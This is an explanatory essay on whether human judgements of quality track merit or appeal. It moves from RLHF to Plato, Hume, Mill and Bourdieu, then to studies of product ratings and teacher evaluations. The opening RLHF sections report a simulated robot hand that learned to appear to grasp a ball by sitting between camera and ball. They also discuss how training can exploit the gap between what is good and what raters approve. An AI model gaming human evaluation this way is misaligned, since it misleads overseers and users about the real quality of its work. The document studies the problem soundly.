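# Do human judgements of quality track merit or appeal, and what follows for learning from human feedback

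## What is the difference between merit and appeal, and what is learning from human feedback?

In June 2017 two AI laboratories, OpenAI and DeepMind, published a method for training software on people's opinions of what it does. A person watches two short clips of the software's behaviour and picks the better one. Over many such choices, the software learns to behave more often in the ways people prefer. In one task a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the hand ended up between the camera and the ball, so it only appeared to grasp it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind essay on machines that satisfy a goal as stated but not as intended, describes the same hand as hovering there.

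Merit and appeal can differ, though people tend to treat them as the same thing. Something's *merit* is how good it is by the standard that fits its purpose, whether or not a given judge notices. Its *appeal* is its power to win people's approval, choice or purchase. For example, a robot hand's grasp of a ball has merit if the ball is in its fingers, and appeal if a person who sees it through a single camera picks that clip.

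OpenAI's researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene so that viewers could judge depth. The hovering motion was as useless as before, but it lost its appeal. This suggests a rough way to tell merit from appeal. If approval of something changes when only the audience, or what the audience can see, has changed, then the change is in its appeal.

The failure doesn't require anyone to be careless or dishonest. The viewers reported what they saw, and the software needed no intention to deceive, because training strengthened whatever motion people picked. The story is an anecdote, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often. OpenAI gives no count of viewers or clips, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which sets out the method in full, never mentions the hand.

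In the same project, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula for a backflip, and by their own account it produced a much less elegant one. A viewer can see nearly everything that matters about a backflip, so the clip that looks better is usually the better one. Discussions of taste, markets and expertise have long raised the question of how much of what people judge is like the backflip and how much is like the hand. The question now matters in engineering too, because companies train AI systems to win human approval.

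### What settles merit

Merit is easy to state for the simulated hand because the simulator tracks where the ball and the fingers are. Most things people rate have no such record. Their merit may rest on an independent test, the verdict of qualified judges, or what a person would endorse on reflection, and a gap between merit and appeal means something different in each case.

Suppose a shop has two air conditioners. One has a strong fan and feels colder to a customer standing in front of it, but the other cools the room by two degrees more in an hour. A thermometer reading settles which is better at cooling a room, just as a calculation settles a sum. When appeal differs from merit in a case like this, the customer has made a factual mistake and will normally change their mind on seeing the reading. Such mistakes can be counted, but only if someone takes the measurement, and people who rate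 things for a living often work without such measurements.

No instrument measures the quality of prose or music. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which he requested from two leading chatbots in February 2025. He asks readers which is better. One rhymes in couplets, while the other has looser rhymes and a line about the fish's three-second memory. If most people prefer the couplets and most poets prefer the other poem, that is a disagreement between two groups of people, and calling the public wrong assumes that poets have an authority the public lacks. Philosophers of taste have argued for centuries over whether anyone has such authority.

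With advice and entertainment, the gap between merit and appeal can be between what a person chooses at the time and what they judge better later, with more information. Lambert imagines someone telling a chatbot that they are panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells them to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single run-through and permission to rest. Most people in a panic would probably pick the warm reply, but whether it was better depends on what the same person would say the day after, knowing how the talk went. Sometimes the two judgements agree. If someone spends an evening on silly videos and is still glad of it next morning, pleasing them was the right aim.

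Real answers mix the three. A chatbot's reply to a question about sleeping badly contains claims about caffeine that researchers could test in a trial, sentences that an editor could judge, and a plan that the reader may or may not be glad of in a month. A rater, meaning a person who scores or compares outputs, usually gives a single judgement of the whole reply.

### From clicks to a trained model

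Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error: a program tries things, receives a number called a reward for each attempt, and adjusts itself to get more. Ordinarily somebody has to write the rule that hands out the number. For a good backflip that is awkward, and for a good answer to an open question nobody knows how to do it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, gets the number from people's choices. For a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) that can already follow instructions, it goes like this:

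1. Sample two answers. The model receives a question and produces two different replies, which is possible because it picks its words partly at random.
2. Record the rater's choice. Many thousands of these records make up the preference data.
3. Fit a reward model. This is a second model, often a modified copy of the first, which takes a question with an answer and puts out a single number. The trainers adjust it until its numbers predict which answers raters chose.
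4. Train the original model against the reward model. It answers fresh questions, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Trainers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

A reward model replaces human raters for most of the training because people are too slow to judge everything the program does. Christiano and colleagues' raters took three to five seconds per comparison, and the programs they were training needed far more practice than anyone could watch. Using a reward model reduced the need for human input by a factor of roughly a thousand. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game took about five hours of labour, which would cost $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

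That saving moves the training signal further from merit. The rater's choice stands in for merit, and the reward model's number stands in for the rater's choice. Each is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one we want, and optimizing hard for a proxy can make it a worse measure of what it stood for.

The raters' instructions widen the gap between merit and appeal a little further. For the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues asked their contractors to pick the clip in which better things happen, and added, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." This sensibly stops people from guessing, but it also excludes anything out of view from their judgements.

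### What the score contains

To turn choices into scores, trainers generally use a formula that two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where P is a probability and exp is the exponential function. Say that A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose A 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 50. Only the difference matters: add ten points to both answers and the prediction stays at 73. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other.

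In fitting, the trainers start with the choices and use the formula to find the scores that make those choices most probable. An answer that wins 73 of 100 comparisons against another therefore scores about one point higher.

Suppose that A is fluent but has a date wrong, while B is correct but dull. Of 100 raters, 73 choose A, most of them without checking the date, which gives A its one-point lead. If A were instead the correct answer and 73 raters chose it because they had checked, its lead would be the same, because r reflects whatever influenced the choice, whether merit or something else. *Lecture 8* of the course accompanying Lambert's book lists some of these influences: helpfulness and honesty, but also tone, format, length, the rater's psychology and culture, and the interface used to show the answers. Separating them requires information beyond the choices themselves, such as a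 list of which dates were right.

The score is also relative. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative, not correct, and that in some pairs both answers are wrong. A model can still learn something useful from such a pair, since one wrong answer may be clearer or less wrong than the other, but a high score doesn't show that an answer is correct.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, however clear the better option. In effect, this caps the model's predicted probability of any choice at 95%. That is a reasonable way to treat slips of attention, which average out over enough comparisons. Mistaking the hand's hovering for grasping is a different sort of error, because everyone who looks through the same camera makes it. Hiring more raters would only have reinforced the mistake in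 the reward model.

Raters can still be useful, and the 2017 experiments include some evidence of this. The researchers trained a learning program on people's choices alone, hiding each task's true score from it, and then used that score to measure how well it had done. On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons came close to matching training on the true score. On most of the seven Atari games, training on human choices worked about as well as training on the choices of an artificial judge that always picked the clip with more points, or slightly worse. In the driving game Enduro, human choices led to better results than standard training on the game's own score, apparently because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car. In Q\*bert, the program trained on human choices never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing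 to watch.

These results call for some caution. The human results on the robot tasks come from a single run each, and one of the authors did the rating for two of the eight tasks. More importantly, merit is unusually easy to see when a robot runs to the right or a car overtakes another. OpenAI itself summarised the method as performing only as well as the rater's sense of what looks correct.

People disagree about how far better procedures can close the gap between merit and appeal. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method's weaknesses, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) class the robot hand as a tractable problem, because the raters lacked information that someone could supply. They class people's capacity to be misled as a fundamental problem, which no version of RLHF removes, because the reward model learns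 from approval and training can exploit "the difference between what is good and what is evaluated positively". They admit that the line between the two classes is soft, but it seems to fall in roughly the right place. White lines worked for the hand because the researchers could see what was wrong and knew which cue was missing. With a long legal opinion or an unfamiliar proof, the person designing the rating screen may be no better able than the rater to see what is wrong.

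By the September 2026 edition of Lambert's book, RLHF had become one stage in a longer process that developers call post-training. Developers have added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a maths problem or runs tests on a piece of code. They now use AI models for much of the remaining rating, often with written principles or a checklist for each question. An AI judgement costs less than a cent, while a person's costs a dollar or more. Preference data is still used mainly where no program can check the answer, such as when judging tone, clarity or which of two goldfish poems is better.

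## Is there any merit beyond what people like?

In Plato's *Gorgias* (fourth century BC, translated by W. R. M. Lamb in 1925), Socrates predicts that if anyone ever takes him to court, he will have nothing to say. He compares himself to a doctor prosecuted by a cook before a jury of children. The cook tells the children that the doctor has cut, burned and starved them and made them drink bitter medicine, while the cook has given them plenty of nice things to eat. The doctor could truthfully answer that he did it all for their health, but Socrates implies that the children would respond with a great outcry.

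The joke rests on a theory that Socrates gives earlier in the dialogue. Medicine and gymnastics are ways of caring for the body. Cooks imitate doctors by pretending to know which foods are best, and self-adornment imitates gymnastics by making people look healthy without exercise. Socrates calls cookery and self-adornment flattery because they aim at what is pleasant and ignore what is best. He also says that cookery is only a knack for giving pleasure, not an art, because a cook can't explain what he does by the nature of what he uses, as a doctor can. Socrates' real target is rhetoric, which he thinks is to justice what cookery is to medicine.

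The comparison works for medicine because health doesn't depend on anyone's enjoyment, so the jury can be wrong about it. A child who hates a medicine can still recover by taking it, and a man can look fit when only a doctor or a trainer could tell that he isn't.

Plato's argument also requires the doctor to know what is healthy. Greek doctors burned and bled patients for complaints that neither treatment could help, so a child who distrusted them was sometimes right. The argument also requires speeches, cities and souls to have something that corresponds to health. Socrates' listeners grant him this for the soul almost at once, but it is far from obvious for a poem or a dinner. The children are good judges of a dinner if its purpose is to give pleasure.

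### Hume's true judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume tried to find a standard for things that have no equivalent of health. He starts from the view that beauty is a feeling in the person who looks or listens, not a quality of the object. On this view, at most one of a thousand different opinions about a matter of fact is right, but none of a thousand different feelings about a poem is mistaken, because a feeling doesn't describe anything outside itself. That seems to confirm the proverb that there is no disputing about tastes.

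Hardly anyone sticks to the proverb that there is no disputing about taste. Hume says that a person who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet, alongside Milton would seem as absurd as one who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife. People treat tastes as equal only when two works are close in quality.

Hume argues that human minds are similar enough for certain qualities to please nearly everyone and others to displease, so long as nothing interferes, though a great deal does. A man with a fever doesn't trust his palate, and a reader who is distracted, inexperienced or envious of the author shouldn't trust his reaction either.

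Hume therefore describes a "true judge", who has five marks:

- Delicacy: he notices small qualities even when they are mixed with many others.
- Practice: he knows the art well, and has gone back to the particular work, since a first reading comes with "a flutter or hurry of thought".
- Comparison: he has met many works, good and bad. Someone who has seen only crude paintings will admire the shine of their colours.
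- Freedom from prejudice: he sets aside any friendship or rivalry with the author, and puts himself in the position of the audience that the author had in mind.
- Good sense: he can follow how the parts fit together and whether the work achieves its purpose, which for a speech is to persuade, for a history to instruct and for a poem to please.

Few people have all five. The standard of taste is the joint verdict of those who do.

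Hume's standard still consists of liking, since he takes a poem's merit to be its power to please people who are paying attention, know the alternatives and have no stake in the result. But merit can differ from appeal, even for a single reader. He thinks florid, superficial beauty pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome, so anyone who collected only first reactions would overrate it. Few philosophers today defend the stronger view that something could be beautiful even if nobody, however well placed, could enjoy it.

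To show that delicacy is real, Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote*. Sancho Panza, Quixote's squire, claims that good judgement in wine runs in his family. Two of his kinsmen once tasted wine from a barrel. Both called it good, but one reported a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughed at them. When the barrel was empty, there was an old key at the bottom with a leather thong tied to it.

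The key proves that the kinsmen tasted something the others missed. Each man detected only half of what was there, which may be why Hume wants a joint verdict. But the key doesn't prove that leather makes wine worse. Everyone in the story assumes it does, but a drinker who enjoyed a hint of leather could taste just as accurately and reach the opposite verdict.

In the arts, Hume's equivalent of the key is a general rule drawn from admired works. A good critic shows a bad one the rule at work in an example where the bad critic feels its effect, then shows that the same rule applies in a case where he felt nothing. The bad critic has to conclude that he missed something.

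According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, Hume never gives a clear example of these rules in the essay, which he wrote in some haste to fill out a volume after withdrawing two other pieces. Elsewhere he does give the example that painters and sculptors should balance their figures, because an unbalanced figure suggests falling and pain.

Hume doesn't expect true judges to agree about everything. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Some people prefer comedy and others tragedy, and most enjoy stories about customs like their own. He regards such differences as blameless and thinks no standard can settle them. He is less tolerant about morals, and thinks that presenting cruelty without any sign of disapproval makes a poem worse.

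### Who chooses the judges?

If good works are the ones that good judges approve, and good judges are the ones who approve good works, nobody can identify either. The philosopher Peter Kivy made the best-known version of this circularity objection to Hume in 1967, and *Not Circular* (Windsor, 2023) defends Hume against it.

Some of the five marks are easy to check without circularity. An observer can find out whether someone reasons well or holds a grudge without asking which poems he likes. Practice and comparison require only that a judge has experienced many works, including bad ones. Delicacy is harder to check because, in the arts, it means more than sharp eyes or ears. A delicate judge also has to respond to the qualities that are apt to please or displease. The obvious way to learn which qualities those are is to ask people with good taste, but then the test for good taste depends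 on already knowing who has it.

Windsor's way out is what later writers call the test of time. Homer pleased Athens and Rome two thousand years before Hume and was still pleasing Paris and London. Fashion, patronage or envy can raise or sink a reputation for a while, but they usually belong to one place and one generation. If a work keeps its admirers through many changes of government, religion and custom, the likeliest explanation is something in the work. On this reading, Hume's argument runs in one direction:

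1. Find the works that have lasted. This requires no critic's authority.
2. Draw general rules from them about what pleases and displeases.
3. Use the rules to find people who notice what others miss.
4. Rely on those people to judge everything else, including works too new for time to have tested.

Windsor illustrates the third step with two visitors to the National Gallery in London who disagree about which of two Caravaggios is better. One points out that in *The Supper at Emmaus* a disciple's outstretched hand is too large for its distance, which the other hadn't noticed. A single case proves little, and the same proportions might be no fault in a cubist painting. But if one visitor keeps noticing faults that the other misses, the other has some reason to defer to him. The rules still can't replace the judges, because an oversized hand is very weak evidence of how good the whole painting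 is.

This removes the logical circle, but the practical one is harder to escape. Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century and didn't recover until the early twentieth. Historians often blame a rival painter, Giovanni Baglione, for the fall and credit a critic, Roberto Longhi, with the recovery. Windsor replies that a work passes the test if it wins lasting and general approval, whatever prompted it. That is fair, but it means the test can give the wrong answer for a very long time, as it would have for Caravaggio in 1800.

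James Noxon, another of Hume's defenders, observed in 1961 that works survive because the people who care most about art preserve them, and that those people earn their reputation by appreciating such works. Windsor answers that masterpieces have everyone's consent, so critics have no special say. This seems to overlook the influence of publishers, teachers and curators, who decide what everyone else gets to see. Familiarity can itself produce liking, an effect that experiments on popularity have tested. Homer, for example, reached many of Hume's readers through schools that made boys learn Greek.

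Hume thought nobody could sensibly treat John Bunyan as the equal of Joseph Addison, any more than Ogilby as the equal of Milton. Addison was a model of polite prose, while Bunyan was a tinker and preacher who wrote *The Pilgrim's Progress*. Today Bunyan probably has more readers, and few critics would find the comparison absurd. If the view that has emerged over time is right, the example supports Hume's theory but counts against his own taste. It also shows that a well-read judge can be sure of something that later looks like the prejudice of his circle.

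Kivy also objected that calling good sense or wide experience a virtue in a critic is already a value judgement. Hume thinks everyone would agree with that judgement, but Windsor doubts it. People may best appreciate some dance music when intoxicated, for example, and the celebrated art critic Clement Greenberg deliberately avoided studying a painting at length before judging it. Windsor suggests that there are many "worlds" of taste, each with its own lasting works and qualified judges. This is a large concession, since a standard for baroque painting can't rank baroque painting against hip hop, but such standards can still apply to many ordinary disputes, such as which of two sonnets is better.

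### Why care what the judges enjoy?

Suppose that true judges exist and that everyone knows who they are. A man loves Thomas Kinkade's mass-market paintings of glowing cottages and finds Caravaggio boring. The judges would get more from Caravaggio, but the man isn't one of them. Why should their enjoyment matter to him?

Jerrold Levinson, an American philosopher of art, called this the real problem with Hume's theory in a 2002 article, *Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem*. It is harder for Hume than for Plato. The children on Plato's jury have a reason to want health even if they hate the medicine, but Hume's standard consists of enjoyment, which the man with the cottages already has.

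Levinson's answer appeals to the man's own interest. Works that have pleased people across centuries and cultures have shown an unusual capacity to reward attention. Ideal critics, Levinson's name for Hume's true judges, are people who can appreciate those works fully. If they prefer one lesser-known work to another, that is evidence that the preferred work has more to offer. Riggle (2013), in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, summarises the underlying view as holding that a work's aesthetic value is its capacity to give ideal critics experiences that are rewarding in themselves. Anyone who wants such experiences therefore has a reason to try what the critics recommend, and to train their taste until they can enjoy it.

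The weak step is the inference that what rewards the critic would also reward the man. The critic's experience might be different from the man's without being better. John Stuart Mill had proposed a way to compare such experiences in chapter 2 of *Utilitarianism* (1861). Mill believed that pleasure and freedom from pain are the only things worth wanting for their own sake, but that some pleasures are of higher quality than others. To rank two pleasures, he asks people who know both well. If all or nearly all of them prefer one, without feeling any duty to do so, it is the more desirable. If they would not give it up for any amount of the other, it is higher in quality. If they disagree, the majority decides.

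This is the reasoning behind Mill's remark that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. The fool may disagree, but he knows only his own side of the question. A critic who grew up with the cottage paintings and later came to love Caravaggio has tried both. If he wouldn't go back, that is some evidence that the man who likes the cottages may be missing something.

Mill saw that many people who know both pleasures choose the lower one, which is an obvious difficulty for his test. A professor of literature may spend most evenings watching quiz shows. Mill says that such people are giving in to temptation, or have lost the capacity for the higher pleasure through lack of time or use. That is surely right sometimes, but if choosing the lower pleasure is enough to disqualify a judge, no result could count against the test.

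It is also unclear whether anyone remains able to enjoy both pleasures. After twenty years of string quartets, a listener may no longer hear a pop song as he did at fifteen, and would then be comparing an experience with a memory. Most people who love difficult novels would not give up everything lighter to have more of them. Mill's test gives useful evidence when experienced people can still enjoy both options and keep freely choosing the same one. It gives much less support for a permanent ranking of kinds of pleasure.

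Levinson himself worried about a different problem. If everyone acquired ideal taste, everyone would prefer the same works and nobody would have a distinctive aesthetic personality. He replied that ideal critics would still have different pasts, would choose differently among works of equal value, and would experience the same works in their own ways. Riggle finds these replies weak, arguing for instance that having a different past doesn't give someone a different taste now.

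Riggle (2015) argues in *On the Aesthetic Ideal* that people stand to lose their attachment to particular works, and that this is what matters, not being unique. He wouldn't mind if every city in the world contained someone with nearly the same taste as his. He imagines Oliver, who loves Proust, Radiohead and the painter Giorgio Morandi and is fairly indifferent to Mozart. An ideal critic named Oscar offers Oliver access to all the beauty in the world. Oliver hesitates, much as he might before a journey that could make him lose his close friends.

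Riggle thinks the capacity to love particular works is part of good taste, and that love tends to limit what else a person wants. He quotes the American painter Charles Burchfield, who loved the countryside around his home and didn't envy Italians their skies. An ideal critic who had to love everything lovable would need to love Proust, ball gowns and death metal, and Riggle can't imagine one person loving all three. If a critic only imagined loving them, his own attachments might get in the way, and a critic with no attachments would have a defective sensibility. Riggle concedes that the most promising reply is that a critic can admire what he doesn't love, and he doesn't claim to have refuted it.

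Hume's standard survives even if Riggle is right. Riggle argues against the ideal critic as a model for living, but he allows that critics who specialise in one art form might still serve as a standard of artistic merit. Oliver can accept that Mozart is greater than Radiohead and still choose to listen to Radiohead. He can't infer from the critics' ranking what he should spend his evening on. The man with the cottages has a reason to give Caravaggio a fair trial, but if the cottages still mean more to him afterwards, it is hard to say what mistake he is making.

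### Taste and social class

Hume, Mill and Levinson all assume that experienced judges enjoy certain works because of what is in them. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued in *Distinction* (1979) that such enjoyment is closely tied to social position. He drew on surveys from the 1960s that asked roughly 1,200 people in Paris, Lille and a small provincial town about their tastes, including in music, painting, furniture and food. Their answers varied with their education and family background. Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* was most popular among university teachers and people in the arts, while *The Blue Danube* was most popular among manual workers and others with little schooling.

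The interviewers also showed people a photograph of an old woman's hands. Working-class respondents tended to talk about the woman, saying how deformed her hands were and how hard she must have worked. People with more education were more likely to comment on it as a photograph or to mention Flaubert.

Bourdieu's explanation is that children in educated families become at ease with the works that schools honour long before they could say they were learning anything. When they grow up, they and others take this ease for a natural gift, so a privilege looks like a personal quality. Because the taste takes time and schooling to acquire, it marks a person's class. When too many people share it, it loses its value as a mark, and those at the top move on to something else.

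This is a serious challenge to Hume. Practice and comparison need leisure. Judges from a single class can share a prejudice that none of them notices. The test of time depends on schools and academies, which a small class ran for most of history. Windsor himself remarks that Hume's examples of excellence reflect a Western classical education, and cites a 1989 article in which Richard Shusterman accuses Hume and Kant of treating social privilege as natural. On this view, true judges agree because they had the same privileged schooling, and their agreement doesn't make their taste better than other people's.

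But Bourdieu's survey can't establish this by itself, because Hume would have predicted much the same results. If good taste takes practice, people with time and money will have more of it. The origin of a skill also doesn't show that the skill is an illusion. Someone may learn about wine only because his father owned a cellar, and still be right that a wine tastes of leather. Bourdieu does weaken the argument from consensus. When judges share the same upbringing, their agreement may be worth little more than one judge's opinion.

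To separate the two views, researchers would need cases where merit and status would lead to different judgements. They could hide the author's name, the price and the prestige of the venue, then see whether experienced judges still agree. They could also alter some works for the worse and check who notices. If the judges' agreement collapsed without the labels, that would favour Bourdieu. If they still caught the alterations, that would show real discernment, but it wouldn't prove that their overall rankings were right, since trained people can often recognise the style their class admires. Experts have had mixed results on tests like these.

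Researchers could also give people the practice that Hume recommends and see what happens to their taste. They would randomly assign people from different social classes to spend several months with either admired works or works that critics despise. If both groups came to like whatever they had been given, familiarity would be enough to explain the change. If people warmed to the admired works and tired of the others, whatever their background, that would be good evidence for Hume.

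Historical evidence provides rougher tests. Bourdieu's theory predicts that high-status admirers will abandon a work once it becomes popular with everyone, whereas Hume's true judges should keep admiring it. Another test is whether a work attracts admirers who have no social standing to gain. *The Pilgrim's Progress* spread among ordinary readers while polite opinion looked down on it, so its survival is hard to attribute to snobbery. American surveys from the 1980s and 1990s further complicate Bourdieu's account. In them, the sociologists Richard Peterson and Roger Kern found that people with highbrow tastes increasingly enjoyed popular music as well. That could be the effect of wide comparison, as Hume would hope, or broad taste may have become the new way to show one's education.

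## How well do ratings match merit where merit can be measured?

TED's *Use online reviews to decide what to buy?* (2019) describes how Bart de Langhe, a marketing professor, chose a car seat for his newborn son. His options were a $300 seat from a well-known brand and a $50 seat from an unknown one. The salesperson recommended the $300 seat, and de Langhe bought it after reading some online reviews, which were largely positive. He later learned that Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products, had scored it significantly lower than the $50 seat for crash protection and ease of use.

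A laboratory can crash-test two car seats to find out which is safer, without relying on Hume's true judges. So it is easier with car seats than with poems to check how often people's ratings pick out the better one.

### Stars and laboratory tests

De Langhe and two colleagues checked whether his experience was typical. In *Navigating by the stars* (de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016), they compared the average Amazon ratings of 1,272 products in 120 categories with Consumer Reports scores. The categories included bike helmets, sunblock, smoke alarms and blood pressure monitors. There were 344,157 individual ratings, according to The Conversation's *How to split the good from the bad in online reviews*.

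The average correlation between star ratings and test scores within a category was 0.18, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Between two products in the same category, the one with more stars has the better test score 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, according to CU Boulder's *Consumers’ trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (2016). The figure rises to about 65% when the products are more than a full star apart.

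These two ways of stating the result are connected. If two measures both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, the chance that they rank a random pair the same way is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For r = 0.18 this gives 56%, close to the share the researchers counted. Stars would need a correlation of about 0.71 to be right three times out of four.

The correlation was negative in 34% of the categories, but this probably doesn't mean that buyers of those products preferred the worse ones. The average category had only ten or eleven products, and with so few, chance alone would make the correlation negative in about three categories in ten even if the true correlation were 0.18 in all of them.

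Star ratings also didn't predict resale prices, which the researchers checked because a reliable product should hold its value. But among products with equal test scores, the more expensive ones and those from premium brands had higher ratings. Shoppers still relied heavily on the average rating to judge quality, and just as heavily when only a few people had rated the product.

The *Journal of Consumer Research* printed three replies alongside the paper. Simonson (2016), in *Imperfect Progress*, objected to its purpose and evidence and called its conclusions overstated. He thought user reviews often greatly improve people's estimates of quality, and that shoppers can decide for themselves how to combine them with other sources. He also doubted that Consumer Reports scores measure objective quality. Winer and Fader (2016), in *Objective vs. Online Ratings*, found the low correlation unsurprising,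 because buyers differ and ratings change over time. They asked why it should matter, given that people consult several sources and learn more from sources that don't overlap. Robert Kozinets said the study covered only a narrow part of consumers' experience, and de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016), in *Star Wars*, agreed with him.

Simonson's point is reasonable for kettles, since a buyer who gives five stars to a handsome kettle that boils slowly may be reporting exactly what he cares about. It is much weaker for smoke alarms. Winer and Fader's argument about separate sources works only if each source carries information about what the shopper wants to know. Coin flips are also separate from crash tests, but they give a shopper no information about which car seat is safer.

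Köcher (2018) tested some of these objections in *Reaching for the Stars*, a doctoral thesis at TU Dortmund. She compared 239,906 Amazon ratings of 1,322 electronic products in 224 categories with scores from Stiftung Warentest, the German equivalent of Consumer Reports. The average correlation was again 0.18. A peculiarity of Consumer Reports is therefore unlikely to explain the American result, although both organisations could share a narrow idea of quality.

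In TU Dortmund University's *Should We Trust the Stars?*, the product that won the German test also had the best average rating in 69 of the 224 categories (31%). With about six products per category, picking at random would have found the winner in at least 17% of them, so ratings carry some information about quality. They carry less than price, which in Köcher's analysis accounted for 9.6% of the variation in test scores that nothing else in the analysis explained, compared with less than 0.5% for average ratings.

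Winer and Fader had suggested that the match between ratings and test scores might change over a product's life, and Köcher found that it did. For newer products, a rating one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average) went with a test score 0.28 standard deviations higher. For older products, she could not detect a relationship. She suggests that early buyers know more about the kind of product they are buying. Another possibility is that many of an old phone's stars date from when it was new, and its competitors have improved since. The meaning of a star can also change over time. *More High-Star Ratings in Product Reviews*, from the German economic research institute ZEW, describes an analysis of over five million reviews by researchers at ZEW and Stanford University. They found that stars had risen while the quality that buyers described in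 their texts had not.

### What a buyer can find out

Economists distinguish goods by when a buyer can check their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated *search goods*, which a buyer can judge before paying, from *experience goods*, which the buyer has to use first. Three years later Michael Darby and Edi Karni added *credence goods*, whose quality the buyer can't check even after using them. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix, where a patient who recovers still can't tell whether he needed the operation.

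Most products have qualities of all three kinds. Parents can see the colour of a car seat in the shop and will know within a week whether the buckle is awkward. Unless they have a crash, they never learn how well the seat protects a child, and even after a crash they don't know how another seat would have done. A parent's five-star rating can be an honest and accurate report on the fabric and the buckle, but it isn't evidence of how well the seat protects a child in a crash.

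This explains the car seat well, but not everything. People use their televisions and vacuum cleaners all the time, yet Köcher's correlation for electronics was as low as the one for a mixed group of products that included helmets and smoke alarms. The trouble may be that most owners have only one of each, which gives them plenty of practice but almost no comparison. De Langhe says accurate evaluation requires testing alternatives side by side, under the same conditions and with measuring instruments. Hume made comparison one of the marks of a true judge for a similar reason.

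The buyers who leave ratings are also unrepresentative of buyers in general. The Conversation reports that only 1.5% of buyers at one large retailer left a review, and those with very good or very bad experiences are the most likely to leave one. Some reviewers never bought the product. One study judged about 16% of restaurant reviews on Yelp to be suspicious or fake.

Ratings can depend on a product's price as well as its quality. Ying Zeng and her colleagues ran six studies in which one group rated products they had used, such as power banks and projectors, and a second group of prospective buyers interpreted the ratings. According to CU Boulder's *You're probably misreading online reviews. Here's why* (2025), raters judged expensive products more harshly because paying more made them expect more. The prospective buyers didn't allow for this, so they underestimated the expensive products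 and sometimes thought the cheap ones were better.

That seems to contradict de Langhe and his colleagues, who found that expensive products got more stars than cheaper ones of equal tested quality. Both findings could be right. A high price may lower ratings by raising buyers' standards, while the brand and finish that usually come with it raise ratings by more. Laboratory scores may also leave out real advantages of expensive products. Raters in Zeng's studies were reasonably judging value for money, but prospective buyers mistook their ratings for judgements of quality.

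### Teachers and what their students learn later

Universities use student evaluations to decide whom to promote, but the evaluations are hard to check because good students may choose good teachers. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) avoids this problem by studying the United States Air Force Academy, where the registrar randomly assigns students to sections of each compulsory course. Everyone taking a course follows the same syllabus and sits the same exam. The mathematics professors divide the marking by question, with one marking the first question for every student and another the second. Students must then take further courses that build on the first, whether or not they liked it.

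The data covered 10,534 students between 2000 and 2007. For introductory calculus, Carrell and West measured how much each professor's students gained in that course and how well the same students did in later courses that require calculus, such as aeronautical engineering. They compared both measures with the professor's average evaluations.

Professors with better evaluations had students who did better in the professor's own course (a rank correlation of 0.36) but worse in later courses (−0.31). By the formula above, a dean who chose between two calculus professors by their evaluations would pick the better teacher for the calculus exam about 62% of the time, but the better teacher for later courses only about 40% of the time. One professor ranked last for later courses and sixth best in evaluations.

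More experienced professors and those with doctorates tended to have students who did worse in calculus and better later on. Carrell and West can only guess at the reason. All the professors saw the exam in advance, so perhaps the junior ones taught what was on it while the senior ones taught more broadly. The students may also have learned different study habits.

The effects are small. A professor one standard deviation better than average raises a student's result by about 5% of a standard deviation, in either the calculus course or the later ones. In calculus that is roughly 0.6% of the final mark. The evidence that the best teachers for the exam harm later learning is also weaker than it looks. Ranking the individual professors gives a correlation of −0.68 between success in the calculus course and success in later ones, but the variances and covariance in the underlying statistical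 model imply only about −0.15, which Carrell and West couldn't distinguish from zero. The individual estimates are noisy, and the correlations with evaluations also depend on them. It is safer to conclude that the professors who do well on one measure are mostly not those who do well on the other, and that those whose teaching lasts don't get better evaluations.

One question on the form asked how effectively the instructor had helped the students learn in the course, and their answers were somewhat accurate by the only measure they had at the time. They could not yet judge what they would remember in aeronautical engineering two years later, which made it a credence quality when they filled in the form. It would therefore be unfair to call them bad judges on this evidence.

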